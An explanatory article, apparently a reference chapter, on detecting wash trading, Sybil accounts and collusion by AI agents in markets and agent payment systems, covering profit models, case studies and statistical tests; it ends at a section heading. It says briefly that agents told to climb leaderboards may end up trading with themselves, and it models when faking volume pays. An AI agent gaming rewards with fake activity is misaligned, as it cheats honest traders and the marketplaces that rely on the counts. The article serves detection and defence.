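# Detecting wash trading and other fake activity by AI agents in markets

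## Wash trades, fake identities and AI agents: the basic ideas

Wash trading means trading with oneself, or with a partner who will give everything back, to make a market look busier than it is. US law bans it in futures markets, and researchers have found a lot of it on cryptocurrency exchanges. AI agents now take part in such markets too. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as orders or payments, without a person approving each one. Agents trade shares and tokens, buy services and rate one another. One person or firm can run a great many agents, which makes wash trading easier and removes some of the signs investigators have relied on to detect it.

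### One operator, ten agents

In a hypothetical online marketplace, AI agents sell each other small services, such as a market summary or a translation, for a dollar each. The marketplace ranks agents by number of sales and every week divides a pool of money among those near the top. A scheme that rewards measured activity with tokens, fee rebates, cash or rank is called an incentive programme. One operator, meaning the person or firm that controls the agents and their accounts, registers ten agents that trade in a ring. Agent 1 buys a summary from agent 2, agent 2 buys one from agent 3, and so on until agent 10 buys from agent 1. After one lap, each agent has spent a dollar and earned a dollar. After a thousand laps, the leaderboard shows 10,000 sales and $10,000 of revenue, but no one has used the summaries and the operator has the same money as before, less any fees. The operator profits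 if the reward is larger than those fees.

Everything in the ring is fake activity, meaning trades, payments, accounts or reviews that someone produces to raise a count rather than to meet outside demand. It is also self-dealing, which means buying from, paying or rating oneself through accounts that appear separate. A five-star review of agent 4 by agent 3 would be self-dealing even if no sale took place.

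"Wash trade" is a narrower term for a trade that leaves ownership and risk unchanged because the same party, or parties acting together, are on both sides. The ten agents would be wash trading if they passed a token round the ring at a steady price, because their operator would own the token throughout and its risk would not change. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures in the United States, also defines wash trading by the absence of market risk or of any change in the trader's position. Each sale in the ring may look normal, because no two agents trade back and forth. One early detection method, described in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021), therefore searches for sets of trades that together leave every trader's position unchanged. Putting each agent in a separate company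 would not help the operator. The *Wash Sale FAQ* from ICE, a futures exchange group, treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries as one principal, and it also includes accounts with only partial common ownership.

The ten accounts are Sybil identities, meaning accounts that look independent but have one operator. The term comes from computer security, where Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Running several accounts is not misconduct in itself, and a firm might use ten agents for ten different jobs. It becomes a problem when a ranking or reward counts each account as a separate participant. Investigators call a group of accounts a cluster when they can link them through evidence such as a shared source of funds.

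Suppose that five of the ten agents belong to somebody else, and the two operators agree to buy from each other and split the reward. This is collusion, or coordination between separately controlled parties for a gain they would not get by competing. The circular sales are still wash trades, so the two terms overlap. *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem* (2021), a study of markets for NFTs (blockchain tokens that each stand for a unique item), even defines wash trading as buyer and seller colluding to inflate volume. The rules of CME Group (2020), another futures exchange operator, also cover a partner who should have known that the trades would cancel out.

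Collusion also doesn't require fake trades. The two operators might sell real summaries to real customers while colluding to keep the price at two dollars. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who chase rising prices. Such trades can transfer real money and risk, and a search for circular trading would miss them.

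Something close to the ten-agent ring may already exist. On the software site GitHub, the user degenpepe7, in *[agdp.io] Add wash trading detection* complained about a leaderboard for ACP, a protocol through which agents hire and pay each other. The leaderboard had a reward pool of $163,000. The user divided each agent's number of distinct buyers by its number of transactions, and classed about 90% of some 657 active agents as "suspicious" or "wash trading". Nobody appears to have verified the allegation, and the user was promoting a dashboard that applies the same test. The test can also mistake honest sellers for wash traders. An agent in the ring has one buyer and a thousand sales, so its ratio is 0.001, far below the user's cut-off of 0.03 for wash trading. An honest data seller with five loyal customers who each order a thousand times has the same ratio.

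### Order books, market makers and wallets

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of standing bids to buy and offers to sell, each with a price and a quantity. If the best bid for a token is $9.98 and the best offer is $10.02, anyone willing to pay $10.02 can buy at once. Traders see the prices but usually not who placed the orders. Two agents with the same operator can therefore trade with each other without other traders knowing, although a stranger may fill one agent's order before the other agent does.

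A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and who earns the gap between the two prices in return for the risk of holding the asset between trades. A market maker might buy 5,000 tokens in a day, sell 5,000, and finish with almost no net position. Judged by net position alone, an honest market maker looks like a wash trader. Unlike a wash trader, however, an honest market maker trades with strangers and carries risk between trades. Exchanges sometimes pay market makers to quote prices in thinly traded products, so honest traders with almost no net position may also be collecting rewards for activity.

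Market makers are prone to trading with themselves by accident. Suppose agent 4 has an offer at $10.02 in the book, decides that the token is worth more, and sends a bid at $10.03 before cancelling the offer. The exchange may then match the two orders. A trade between an account's own buy and sell orders is called a self-match, whether or not anyone intended it. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents legitimate market-making tasks in a simulated market and found that the agents sometimes matched their own orders by accident. Human-built algorithms do this too. *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014), from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, covers the wider problem of accidental trades within one firm. FINRA generally accepts these trades as genuine if they come from unrelated algorithms or separate strategies.

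Either a gate or a detector can catch a self-match. A gate is a check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. A detector is a rule or model that inspects recorded activity and raises an alert. A detector will sometimes flag legitimate cases, and the share of them that it flags is its false alarm rate.

Agents that buy services usually pay directly from a wallet rather than trading through an order book. On a blockchain, a shared public record of transfers, a wallet appears as an address, and whoever holds its secret key can send money from it. Anyone can open another address in moments without giving a name. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, uses "digital wallet" more broadly, to include accounts that a company holds on a user's behalf and payment credentials that a user lends to an agent.

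The money in these wallets is often a stablecoin, a token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins suit software because a program can send a tenth of a cent without a bank account. A common way to do so is x402, a protocol for paying for web resources with stablecoin transfers recorded on a blockchain. The agent asks for the resource, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent signs an authorisation to pay. A service called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. Each completed payment is called a settlement.

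### How an agent differs from a trading script

Software has traded for decades. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Liz Martin of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever" and calls agents the next step. A fixed script, which Mao and colleagues call a "programmatic trader", follows rules written beforehand, such as buying 100 shares if the price falls below $20 and selling them at $22. They define an autonomous financial agent as one that runs on a large language model, holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes its own transactions, interacts with outside systems and doesn't need human approval for each transaction. The definition excludes tools that wait for a person to confirm every trade and chatbots that only give advice.

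An agent works in a loop, in which the model calls a function, reads the result and picks the next call. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the US retail broker, lists the functions that a customer's agent can call: it can fetch share quotes, look up the customer's holdings, simulate an order to see any warnings, place the order and cancel it. The customer supplies a goal and some limits, and remains responsible for whatever the agent does. Unlike someone who writes a wash-trading script, an operator who tells an agent to climb a leaderboard hasn't specified any wash trades, but the agent might still end up trading with itself.

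Shopping agents run the same loop with shops in place of exchanges. *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* (Roberts, 2026) reports the company's example of a customer who tells an agent to buy a new sneaker release whenever its price drops below $300. Agents can also act for both the buyer and the seller in a genuine sale. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a classified marketplace for a week among employees in its San Francisco office. Copies of its model Claude did all the buying and selling, each with $100 to spend for the employee it represented. The belongings changed hands between different people even though the same model acted for both sides, so finding the same model on both sides of a trade is poor evidence that one operator controls both.

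It is hard to say how many agents trade without supervision. Robinhood (2026) announced in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts, and Ang reports that the exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have added similar features. But an account holder's agent may not trade autonomously. The version that Robinhood is building into its app requires customers to approve each trade by default, and an agent with that setting on would not meet Mao and colleagues' definition. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), professional traders say that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep people in the job for a while yet.

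### Who sees which records

An exchange has the fullest view of its own market because it records every order, including cancelled ones, and the account behind it. But it cannot easily tell when one operator has opened several accounts under different names, or see what that operator does elsewhere. A broker that hosts agents may have a new kind of record, the instructions that customers give their agents. When it launched agentic trading in May, Robinhood (2026) said that its support staff could compare what a customer had asked the agent to do with what the agent did. Robinhood offers this as a way to settle disputes, but a record of instructions could also show whether a self-match was an accident or the customer asked for it.

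A regulator can demand records from the exchanges and brokers it supervises, compare them and identify the account holders. When the CFTC applies position limits, it combines the futures positions that one trader, or a group acting together, owns or controls. A regulator may not be able to get the same records from venues outside its jurisdiction.

Outside researchers have much less information. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2022) used trades from 29 cryptocurrency exchanges, which a data company had collected through the exchanges' own interfaces. Such public feeds normally give each trade's price, size and time, but not the traders' identities. From this data, Cong and colleagues estimated how much of an exchange's volume was fake, but they did not try to identify particular wash trades. Other researchers confirmed wash trading directly using leaked account data from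 Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange that has since closed, which showed individual traders filling their own orders.

Blockchain data have the opposite gap, because anyone can follow every transfer between addresses, but nothing on the chain shows who controls them. With x402 payments, even the buyer is easy to misidentify, and counting the addresses that submit payments would count facilitators instead of buyers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, separate the facilitator, whose address submits the payment, from the payer, who signed for it, and from the operator, who may control many payers and recipients.

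### Honest agents are automated too

Investigators have often recognised fake activity because it looked automated. An analyst testing the visual tool in *NFTDisk* (2023) noticed a group of addresses that traded heavily while each held only one or two NFTs, and concluded that they were pre-programmed robots. Cong and colleagues applied the same idea statistically. People tend to choose round numbers when they trade, unlike programs, so a large surplus of unrounded trade sizes suggested automated volume. Because honest algorithms also produce unrounded trades, they used regulated exchanges as a benchmark. This works only if honest traders are automated to a similar degree on regulated and unregulated exchanges.

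Ling and colleagues argue that most of these signs no longer work for payments between agents. An honest agent buys around the clock, often at regular intervals, and pays the same tiny amount each time because the seller charges a fixed price, perhaps $0.001 per request. Shared funding is also ambiguous now, because a company that manages wallets for thousands of customers may top them all up from one treasury. On the blockchain, this looks just like an operator funding a set of Sybil identities.

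On their account, the two still differ in whether the money ends up with someone outside the payer's control. In the ten-agent ring it never does. This is a better test than looking for robots, but it requires knowing which accounts belong together, which the blockchain doesn't record. It also requires following the dollar through the other nine agents and back to Agent 1, because Agent 1's purchase of a one-dollar summary looks ordinary on its own. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), a study of a running market with many agents, makes the related point that market misconduct shows up in sequences of actions.

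The evidence on how well anyone can do this comes from different kinds of work. Economic theory can predict when faking should be profitable, and trade statistics can show that a market's volume is implausible, but neither identifies who is responsible. Network analysis links particular accounts, though researchers must then infer who owns them. Official cases come closest to proving ownership and intent, but they cover only the conduct that authorities chose to pursue. Measurements of whole payment systems avoid that selection, but the blockchain accounts they cover are anonymous. In experiments, researchers know who controls every agent because they set the agents up, but it is unclear how closely a simulated market resembles a real one.

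## When faking activity pays

If we make one assumption about how the marketplace divides the reward, we can calculate how much the ten-agent ring should trade and when it should not trade at all.

### A pool shared by volume

Suppose a marketplace divides a pool of R dollars among traders in proportion to their volume. Honest traders account for H dollars of volume. One operator adds V dollars of fake volume, at a cost of c per dollar traded. The operator's profit is

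R·V/(H + V) − c·V

The first term is the operator's share of the pool. It grows more and more slowly as V rises, because new fake trades increasingly take reward away from the operator's own earlier ones. Costs rise in a straight line. An extra dollar of fake volume adds R·H/(H + V)² to the reward and c to the costs, and the operator should stop when the two are equal, at

V* = √(R·H/c) − H

This is above zero only if R/H > c. R/H is the reward per dollar of volume when nobody fakes, so faking pays whenever that reward is larger than the cost of trading a dollar.

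In one example, traders share a $100,000 reward pool in proportion to their volume, honest volume is $10 million, and fake trades cost 0.1% of their value. Before any faking, the pool pays one cent per dollar traded, ten times the cost of faking that dollar. The operator's profit is highest at about $21.6 million of fake volume, more than twice the honest volume. At that level, the operator collects 68% of the pool, spends about $21,600 on fake trades and makes a profit of about $46,750.

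At a cost of 1%, V* falls to zero and faking stops. But honest traders pay that cost too, and on their $10 million of volume it comes to $100,000, the whole pool. Whatever the numbers, faking stops only when honest traders' costs are at least as large as the reward. Against a single faker, honest traders do best at a cost of 0.25%, where they keep $25,000 of the pool after costs. A marketplace that collects the cost as a fee could refund it, but a refund in proportion to volume would lower c again.

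| Cost per dollar | Independent fakers | Fake volume | Fakers' combined profit | Honest traders' rewards | Honest traders' costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | $21.6 million | $46,750 | $31,600 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | $48.5 million | $34,400 | $17,100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | $81.1 million | $7,900 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | unlimited | $90 million | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.25% | 1 | $10 million | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
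| 1% | any number | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Competition between fakers makes things worse for everyone else. Each faker ignores the effect of its trades on the others' shares, so together they trade more than a single operator would. With unlimited entry, volume grows until the pool pays exactly c per dollar, and honest traders' rewards only cover their costs. The same overtrading could happen inside one operation if the operator told each of ten agents to maximise its own reward. The operator would then earn $7,900, as in the ten-faker row, instead of $46,750.

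Suppose the marketplace catches the operator with probability p and withholds the reward. The expected pool shrinks to (1 − p)·R. In the example, the marketplace would have to catch 90% of fakers to make faking unprofitable. A fine helps if someone can collect it. With a 10% chance of detection, the best fake volume earns $40,000 on average before any fine, so the fine would have to exceed $400,000. A flat fine affects whether the operator fakes activity but not how much, whereas a fine per fake dollar works like a higher c.

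An anonymous operator can disappear without paying a fine, so the marketplace may ask for a deposit in advance. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models such deposits for agents that can abandon a bad reputation and return under a new name. A deposit makes cheating less tempting but also raises the cost of operating honestly.

An exchange that fakes its own volume pays the trading fees to itself, so its c is close to zero, and V* grows without limit as c approaches zero. At a cost of 0.001%, the best fake volume in the example is about $306 million. The prize has to come from outside, for instance from customers who choose an exchange by its reported volume. In practice, the main limit is how much volume people will believe.

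### Four kinds of incentive programme

**Trading rewards.** The NFT marketplace LooksRare used almost exactly the formula above. It divided a daily quantity of its own token, LOOKS, among users in proportion to their share of that day's volume. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) dates the peak of NFT wash trading to 11 January 2022, the day after LooksRare launched. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022) followed trades up to 18 January and classed 84.79% of LooksRare's volume, about $3.3 billion, as wash trading. That covers only about the first week of the reward schedule, which ran for 721 days with rewards falling in phases, according to *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024).

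In one of La Morgia and colleagues' cases, two accounts sold the same NFT back and forth eight times in under an hour. They traded 5,734 ETH (Ethereum's currency), paid about 115 ETH in fees and claimed LOOKS tokens worth about $1.49 million, for a net gain of about $1.1 million. The reward was about 7.7% of the volume and the cost about 2%. Under the model, other fakers should have entered until the reward also fell to 2%. But they had only a few days to do so, and the model leaves out the need for capital, which was about $3 million for the first purchase alone.

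La Morgia and colleagues found that about 80% of the 457 operations that claimed rewards on LooksRare made a profit. They suggest that the rest may have lost money because the token's price fell or because everyone else traded heavily that day, neither of which a wash trader knows in advance. On marketplaces without rewards, wash traders who tried to push up an NFT's price and resell it lost money about half the time after fees. The marketplace Rarible used the same reward formula as LooksRare, yet wash trades made up only 2.6% of its volume. The formula alone therefore doesn't cause heavy wash trading, and the model suggests that the difference comes from the size of the reward relative to honest volume and costs.

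Costs also differ between marketplaces. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* lists fees of 0.5% at X2Y2 and 2% at LooksRare, so faking trades would pay at X2Y2 with a quarter of the reward rate needed at LooksRare. Royalties, which send part of each sale to the NFT's creator, add to the cost. An analyst using *NFTDisk* formed the rough impression that royalties restrain wash trading.

**Airdrops.** An airdrop gives tokens to accounts that pass some test of past activity. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish, 2024) cites Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, which set aside tokens worth roughly $1.6 billion for users. By one estimate, nearly half of the receiving addresses belonged to people with several addresses, and almost 22% were in clusters of 20 or more addresses.

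The number of fake accounts worth opening depends on how the platform pays rewards. If it pays a fixed amount per account, and that amount is more than an account costs to set up, every extra account is profitable and there is no natural limit. If accounts share a fixed pool, each new account reduces the reward per account. In Halaburda and colleagues' model, fakers open accounts until each account's reward falls to its cost, so the number of accounts equals the pool divided by the cost per account. A pool of $1 million and a cost of $5 per account would attract 200,000 accounts.

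A platform can announce an airdrop only after the activity it rewards has taken place, so that nobody can farm it on purpose. But people then farm in the hope of the next one, as some traders may have done on the prediction market Polymarket. This is a gamble, and *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025), which estimated the profits of reported groups of airdrop hunters on two blockchain projects, Hop Protocol and LayerZero, found that some lost money.

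Halaburda and colleagues also argue that platforms can be too strict with farmers. If a platform rewards a task that is useful in itself, such as supplying funds that others can trade against, farmers may do it more cheaply than ordinary users, who then benefit from a better platform. The argument does not apply to trading done only to generate volume.

**Maker rebates.** Many exchanges pay a small rebate to the maker, the trader whose order was already waiting in the book, and charge a fee to whoever trades against it. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2021), alleged that a Florida trader, Suyun Gu, collected these rebates by trading options with himself. He placed the waiting orders through brokers that passed the rebate on to customers, and the matching orders through brokers that didn't charge the fee. He therefore made money on each trade, and trading more didn't reduce the rebate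 per trade, because it was a fixed payment rather than a share of a pool. He chose options that few others wanted, so that he could more easily trade with himself. The SEC counted about 11,400 of these trades and at least $668,671 in rebates.

Gu's friend Yong Lee allegedly made $51,334 in the same way. Without admitting or denying the allegations, he agreed to give up that sum and pay $515 in interest and a $25,000 penalty. On those figures alone, a trader could expect to profit from the scheme unless the chance of getting caught was at least about two in three, although legal costs and the court order against Lee add to the deterrent.

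A volume ranking usually rewards position, so the cost of faking activity depends on the gap to the next competitor. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates this cost for sellers paid through x402. Reaching first place in a ranking by raw usage would take 12.8 million fake payments and about $217,500 in network fees, while a place in the top ten would cost only $848.

The benefit of faking trades can be indirect. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* found $159 million of manipulated volume on two exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta. It suggests that founders of obscure tokens faked trades to get attention and a listing on a better-known exchange, but this motive is a guess, since it can't be determined from the trades.

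Agent markets now have their own incentive programmes. In February 2026 Virtuals, the project behind the ACP protocol, began distributing up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026) reports that some participants tried to manipulate the first round, and that Virtuals responded with an integrity measure called Agent Score.

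### What agents change

Agents can reduce the labour of faking activity, which includes opening accounts, giving each one a plausible history, writing reviews and varying the trades. Halaburda and colleagues note that specialised farmers already save money by reusing wallets and automated routines across many accounts. Gatta and colleagues expect software to take over creating, running and coordinating identities as well. Agents don't avoid exchange fees, however. On LooksRare an agent would have paid the same 2% as anyone else, and x402 payment volume fell when a fee began, as a later section describes.

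The effect should therefore be largest where labour is most of the cost, as with airdrop tasks and reviews. If agents cut the cost of a qualifying account in the airdrop example from $5 to 50 cents, the pool would attract 2 million accounts instead of 200,000. The platform would pay out the same $1 million, but each honest user would get a tenth as much.

Agents may also adapt faster. A faker with a good estimate of the day's honest volume and the token's price can avoid some of the losses that wash traders took on LooksRare, and an agent could update both estimates every few minutes. It could also change tactics when a marketplace closes its accounts. According to the SEC, Gu did this by hand after brokers shut him out, using accounts in other people's names and hiding his location. These are inferences from the model and older schemes, and they don't show how much cheaper agents have made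 faking so far.

### Why splitting accounts is hard to prevent

Treating all of an operator's accounts as one is a limited defence when a reward pool is shared in proportion to volume, because ten accounts with $1 million of volume each receive the same total as one account with $10 million. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) proves that proportional sharing is both Sybil-proof, meaning that nobody gains by splitting into several identities, and collusion-proof. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) reports that it is the only rule with these and a few other basic properties. But both works concern rewards for producing blocks, the batches of transactions that make up a blockchain. Contributing to a block takes computing power or other resources, while anyone can create trading volume by moving the same dollar in a circle, so a Sybil-proof rule can still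 reward wash trades.

Other rules also make splitting profitable. A marketplace that wanted to favour small traders might reward each account in proportion to the square root of its volume. An operator who split the same volume evenly across ten accounts would then multiply its total reward by √10, or about 3.2. Fixed rewards per account and rankings by number of customers have the same weakness.

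In his 2002 paper, Douceur considered two ways to check identities without a trusted authority. A system can test each account directly, for example with a computing puzzle that would keep one ordinary machine busy. But someone with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. The system must also test everyone at the same time, or one machine can solve the puzzles in turn and create any number of identities. Alternatively, accepted accounts can vouch for new ones. But if a new account needs only q others to vouch for it, a group that controls q accounts can get any number of fakes accepted.

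Puzzles work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and solve them at the same time, which Douceur considered unrealistic for a large system. They also burden honest newcomers, because each puzzle must use up most of the weakest newcomer's resources. Certification by a trusted authority avoids both problems. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls it the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but the authority must ensure that nobody gets two certificates. Newcomers must also satisfy the authority before they can trade, and an open agent market may not have one.

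Another approach is to assume that people will use false names and try to make doing so pointless. Makoto Yokoo and co-authors studied this in auctions of several items. Suppose a rival bids $10 for a pair of items and nothing for either alone, and you value the pair at $12. In a standard design, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. If you bid honestly, you win and pay $10. If you instead open two accounts and bid $10 from each for a different item, both accounts win and pay nothing, because removing either one would still leave the other bidders, including your other account, with $10 of value.

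An auction is false-name-proof if bidding honestly from one account is always the best strategy. Yokoo and co-authors proved that no such auction for several items can always give them to the people who value them most. One simple false-name-proof auction sells all the items as a single lot to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid, but a newcomer who wants only one item can't buy it separately. Rebates have a similar problem. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (2023) constructs a Sybil-proof rule for sharing value among n participants, but in the worst case the rule guarantees a payout of only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the total, or 1/512 with ten participants.

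### Trust that has to flow from somewhere

Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied reputation systems that score each account from a network of ratings or transactions, and proved that no symmetric system is Sybil-proof. A symmetric system uses only the shape of the network and gives no account special status, so an attacker can copy the whole network with fake accounts, and the copy of the best-rated account gets the same score as the original. A system can resist this if it measures trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer's own contacts. But somebody has to choose an honest starting point, and a newcomer with no connection to it has no reputation, however good its service.

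Most such systems treat trust like water flowing through pipes of limited width. The narrowest set of pipes between a buyer and a seller limits how much trust can flow from the buyer to the seller. A faker can add any number of wide pipes among its own accounts, but this doesn't widen the pipes that lead to those accounts from outside.

Ramji and colleagues use past x402 payments to link buyers to sellers. A new seller gets a rating from a buyer only if some third party has paid both that seller and one that the buyer already uses. To forge this link, an operator has to pay a seller that the buyer already uses. They prove that m dollars spent this way can buy a rating of at most m, no matter how many accounts the operator uses. The proof assumes that the operator doesn't own any seller the buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has paid the operator's service.

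The test covered 813 buyers who later chose a new seller. With the best method tested, an operator would need to spend $8,259 to rank first in every buyer's list, a fifth of what those buyers had spent in total. Beating a simple count of shared customers would cost $358. Targeted attacks are cheaper. Ranking first for the largest buyer alone would cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. New sellers stay unrated until a shared customer tries them, and new buyers get no ratings until they have paid someone.

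*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) applies the same principle to individual payments. Each agent extends a limited dollar amount of trust to others. A payment goes through only if paths from buyer to seller have enough unused trust to cover it, and the system reserves that amount along those paths. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the reserved trust and increases the buyer's direct trust in the seller by the value of the payment. If the buyer is dissatisfied, the system permanently deletes the reserved trust. If the buyer gives no verdict by a deadline, the system treats the verdict as neutral and releases the reserved trust.

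This caps losses, so if honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to a group of fakes, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any one time. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, and the cap did not change. Under a policy that counted positive reviews, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. This matters because a forged review can cost less than a cent in network fees. Circular payments within the group don't raise the cap either, although a leaderboard that counts them would still pay out.

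The system starts from a set of accounts, called TrustRoots, that everyone assumes are honest. A new seller can buy an initial amount of trust from one of them, dollar for dollar, and never gets the money back. An honest newcomer who wants to accept $20 of business at a time therefore pays $20 to enter, the same as a fraudster, and must earn any further trust through satisfied customers.

The network also has to be dense enough to carry payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions and found that 44 of 100 test payments could not go through by any route. In denser simulated networks, nearly all payments went through. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum prices, which is high for x402, where Ramji and colleagues put the median payment at one cent.

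An operator can still steal repeatedly, because the cap applies at each moment and not to the total over time. A seller that cheats buyers who don't notice before the deadline gets its trust back and can cheat again.

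## Statistical tests on trade sizes

The model of rewards and costs predicts where faking should be profitable, but not whether anyone is doing it. Several tests for fake volume need only an exchange's public list of trades. Researchers compare the list with the patterns honest trading usually produces, and treat large differences as a sign of fake volume.

### First digits

Benford's law, which Frank Benford described in 1938, gives the share of numbers in a data set that should begin with each digit from 1 to 9. For digit d, the expected share is

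P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30.1% of numbers should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. The pattern arises when quantities grow or shrink by percentages. Something that grows by 10% a day takes about seven days to get from 1 to 2 but only about one day to get from 9 to 10, so on a random day it is much more likely to begin with 1. The same happens between 10 and 20 and between 100 and 200. The law therefore suits data that spread over several orders of magnitude, as trade sizes often do, and it holds whether the sizes are in bitcoin or in dollars.

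If a wash trader's script picks sizes at random between 1 and 10 tokens, each digit from 1 to 9 will come first in about 111 of 1,000 trades. Benford's law predicts that 301 will start with 1 and 46 with 9. The mismatch is usually measured with the chi-square statistic. For each digit, you square the difference between the observed and expected counts and divide by the expected count, then add up the nine results. The ones contribute about 120 and the nines about 93, and the total is about 402. Data that follow the law would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. An honest seller who charges everyone a dollar would score even higher than the script, because every payment begins with 1, so the test is no use for fixed-price sales between agents.

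For the same percentage deviation, chi-square also grows with the number of trades. In the data that Cong and colleagues used, 32.75% of bitcoin trades on Coinbase began with 1, slightly more than the 30.1% that Benford's law predicts. In a million trades, that excess would add more than 2,300 to the statistic, and a reputable exchange would fail the test. Because their sample had 448 million trades, they calculated the statistic from percentages instead of counts. Calculated this way, evenly spread digits score about 40. This avoids failing exchanges over small deviations, but the 15.5 threshold no longer corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive.

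### Round sizes and large trades

People prefer round trade sizes because they take less thought and, according to one theory, make it quicker to agree on a trade. Genuine trades should therefore cluster at round sizes, while a script that draws sizes at random will make the clusters less pronounced. Cong and colleagues compared the share of trades at a round size with the share at the most common unrounded size nearby. On the exchange Bitstamp, for example, 16.42% of trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, while the most common unrounded size accounted for 2.54%. They then tested whether the average difference across many round sizes was above zero.

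The largest trades tend to follow a power law, in which the share of trades larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 1.5, trades above 10 bitcoin are about 2.8 times as common as trades above 20. Studies of stock markets have found values of α around 1.5, and nearly always between 1 and 2. One explanation is that a few investors are far larger than the rest, and big investors trade as much as they can without moving the price against themselves, so a few trades are far larger too. If a script keeps its trades small to avoid attention, their sizes need not follow this pattern.

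Cong and colleagues applied all three tests to trades in bitcoin, ether, Litecoin and XRP from July to November 2019. They used Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini as the benchmark because these were the three exchanges with a licence from New York's financial regulator. These exchanges passed every test. The other 26 did much worse, especially the 16 with the least web traffic. Half of those 16 violated Benford's law in at least one coin, half showed no clustering in any coin, and ten had tail exponents outside the range of 1 to 2 for every coin.

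With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, an honest exchange would have a 46% chance of failing at least one. But more than half of the unregulated exchanges failed at least half of their tests, which chance would not explain. A joint test that corrected for the number of comparisons gave similar results.

### From missing round trades to fake volume

Cong and colleagues also estimated how much volume was fake, which failing a test doesn't show. They counted a bitcoin trade as round if its size was a multiple of 0.01 bitcoin, worth about $80 to $100 at the time. On the regulated exchanges, they measured how much unrounded volume normally accompanies a given amount of round volume. They used this to calculate how much unrounded volume to expect on each unregulated exchange, and classed any excess as wash trading.

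In a simplified example, round trades make up 30% of honest volume, which is close to their share of trades on the regulated exchanges. An unregulated exchange reports $100 million of volume, of which $6 million comes from round trades. That $6 million should come with $14 million of unrounded trades, making $20 million of honest volume. The method classes the other $80 million as fake.

With this method, they estimated that 77.5% of the volume reported by unregulated exchanges was fake. The figure was 53.4% for the ten exchanges with more web traffic and about 82% for the other 16. When they adjusted for features such as an exchange's age and number of visitors, the average fell to about 61%.

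As a check, they used each pair of regulated exchanges to predict the third, and the method classed less than 5% of volume as fake on average. This shows that the three regulated exchanges resemble one another, but not that honest traders elsewhere round their trades as often. The adjustment for exchange features has the same weakness, because it relies on data from only three exchanges.

The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose only 10% of honest volume on the example exchange was round, because more of its honest customers used algorithms. The $6 million of round trades would then imply $60 million of honest volume, and the estimated fake share would fall from 80% to 40%. If only 6% of honest volume was round, the estimated fake share would be zero. In a market full of honest AI agents that don't favor round numbers, a benchmark from human traders would make almost all volume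 look fake.

### Other reasons for abnormal trades

Unregulated exchanges might attract different customers, including some who run more algorithms, and large traders often split their orders into small pieces to hide their plans. Cong and colleagues reply that trading algorithms usually work the same way on any exchange, but their source is a 2019 report by Alameda, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, an exchange that later collapsed in a fraud. They also point out that traders did not leave Coinbase after it received its New York licence.

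Their best argument is that an innocent explanation for one test result may not explain another. More algorithmic trading would reduce rounding but shouldn't affect the first digits of trade sizes, so it can't easily explain why many of the same exchanges also violated Benford's law.

Exchanges also had an incentive to fake volume. CoinMarketCap, a popular data site, ranked them almost entirely by reported volume, and Cong and colleagues estimate that faking 70% of its volume would move an exchange up more than 25 places. Newer exchanges, which needed attention more, seemed to fake a larger share of their volume, an average of 81% on those less than five years old compared with 48% on older ones.

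Trade sizes alone don't show whether the exchange or its customers made any fake trades. Fcoin's trade sizes didn't follow Benford's law for most coins, but its customers had a reason to trade with themselves. Fcoin paid them in its own token for trading, much as LooksRare did.

### Patterns over time

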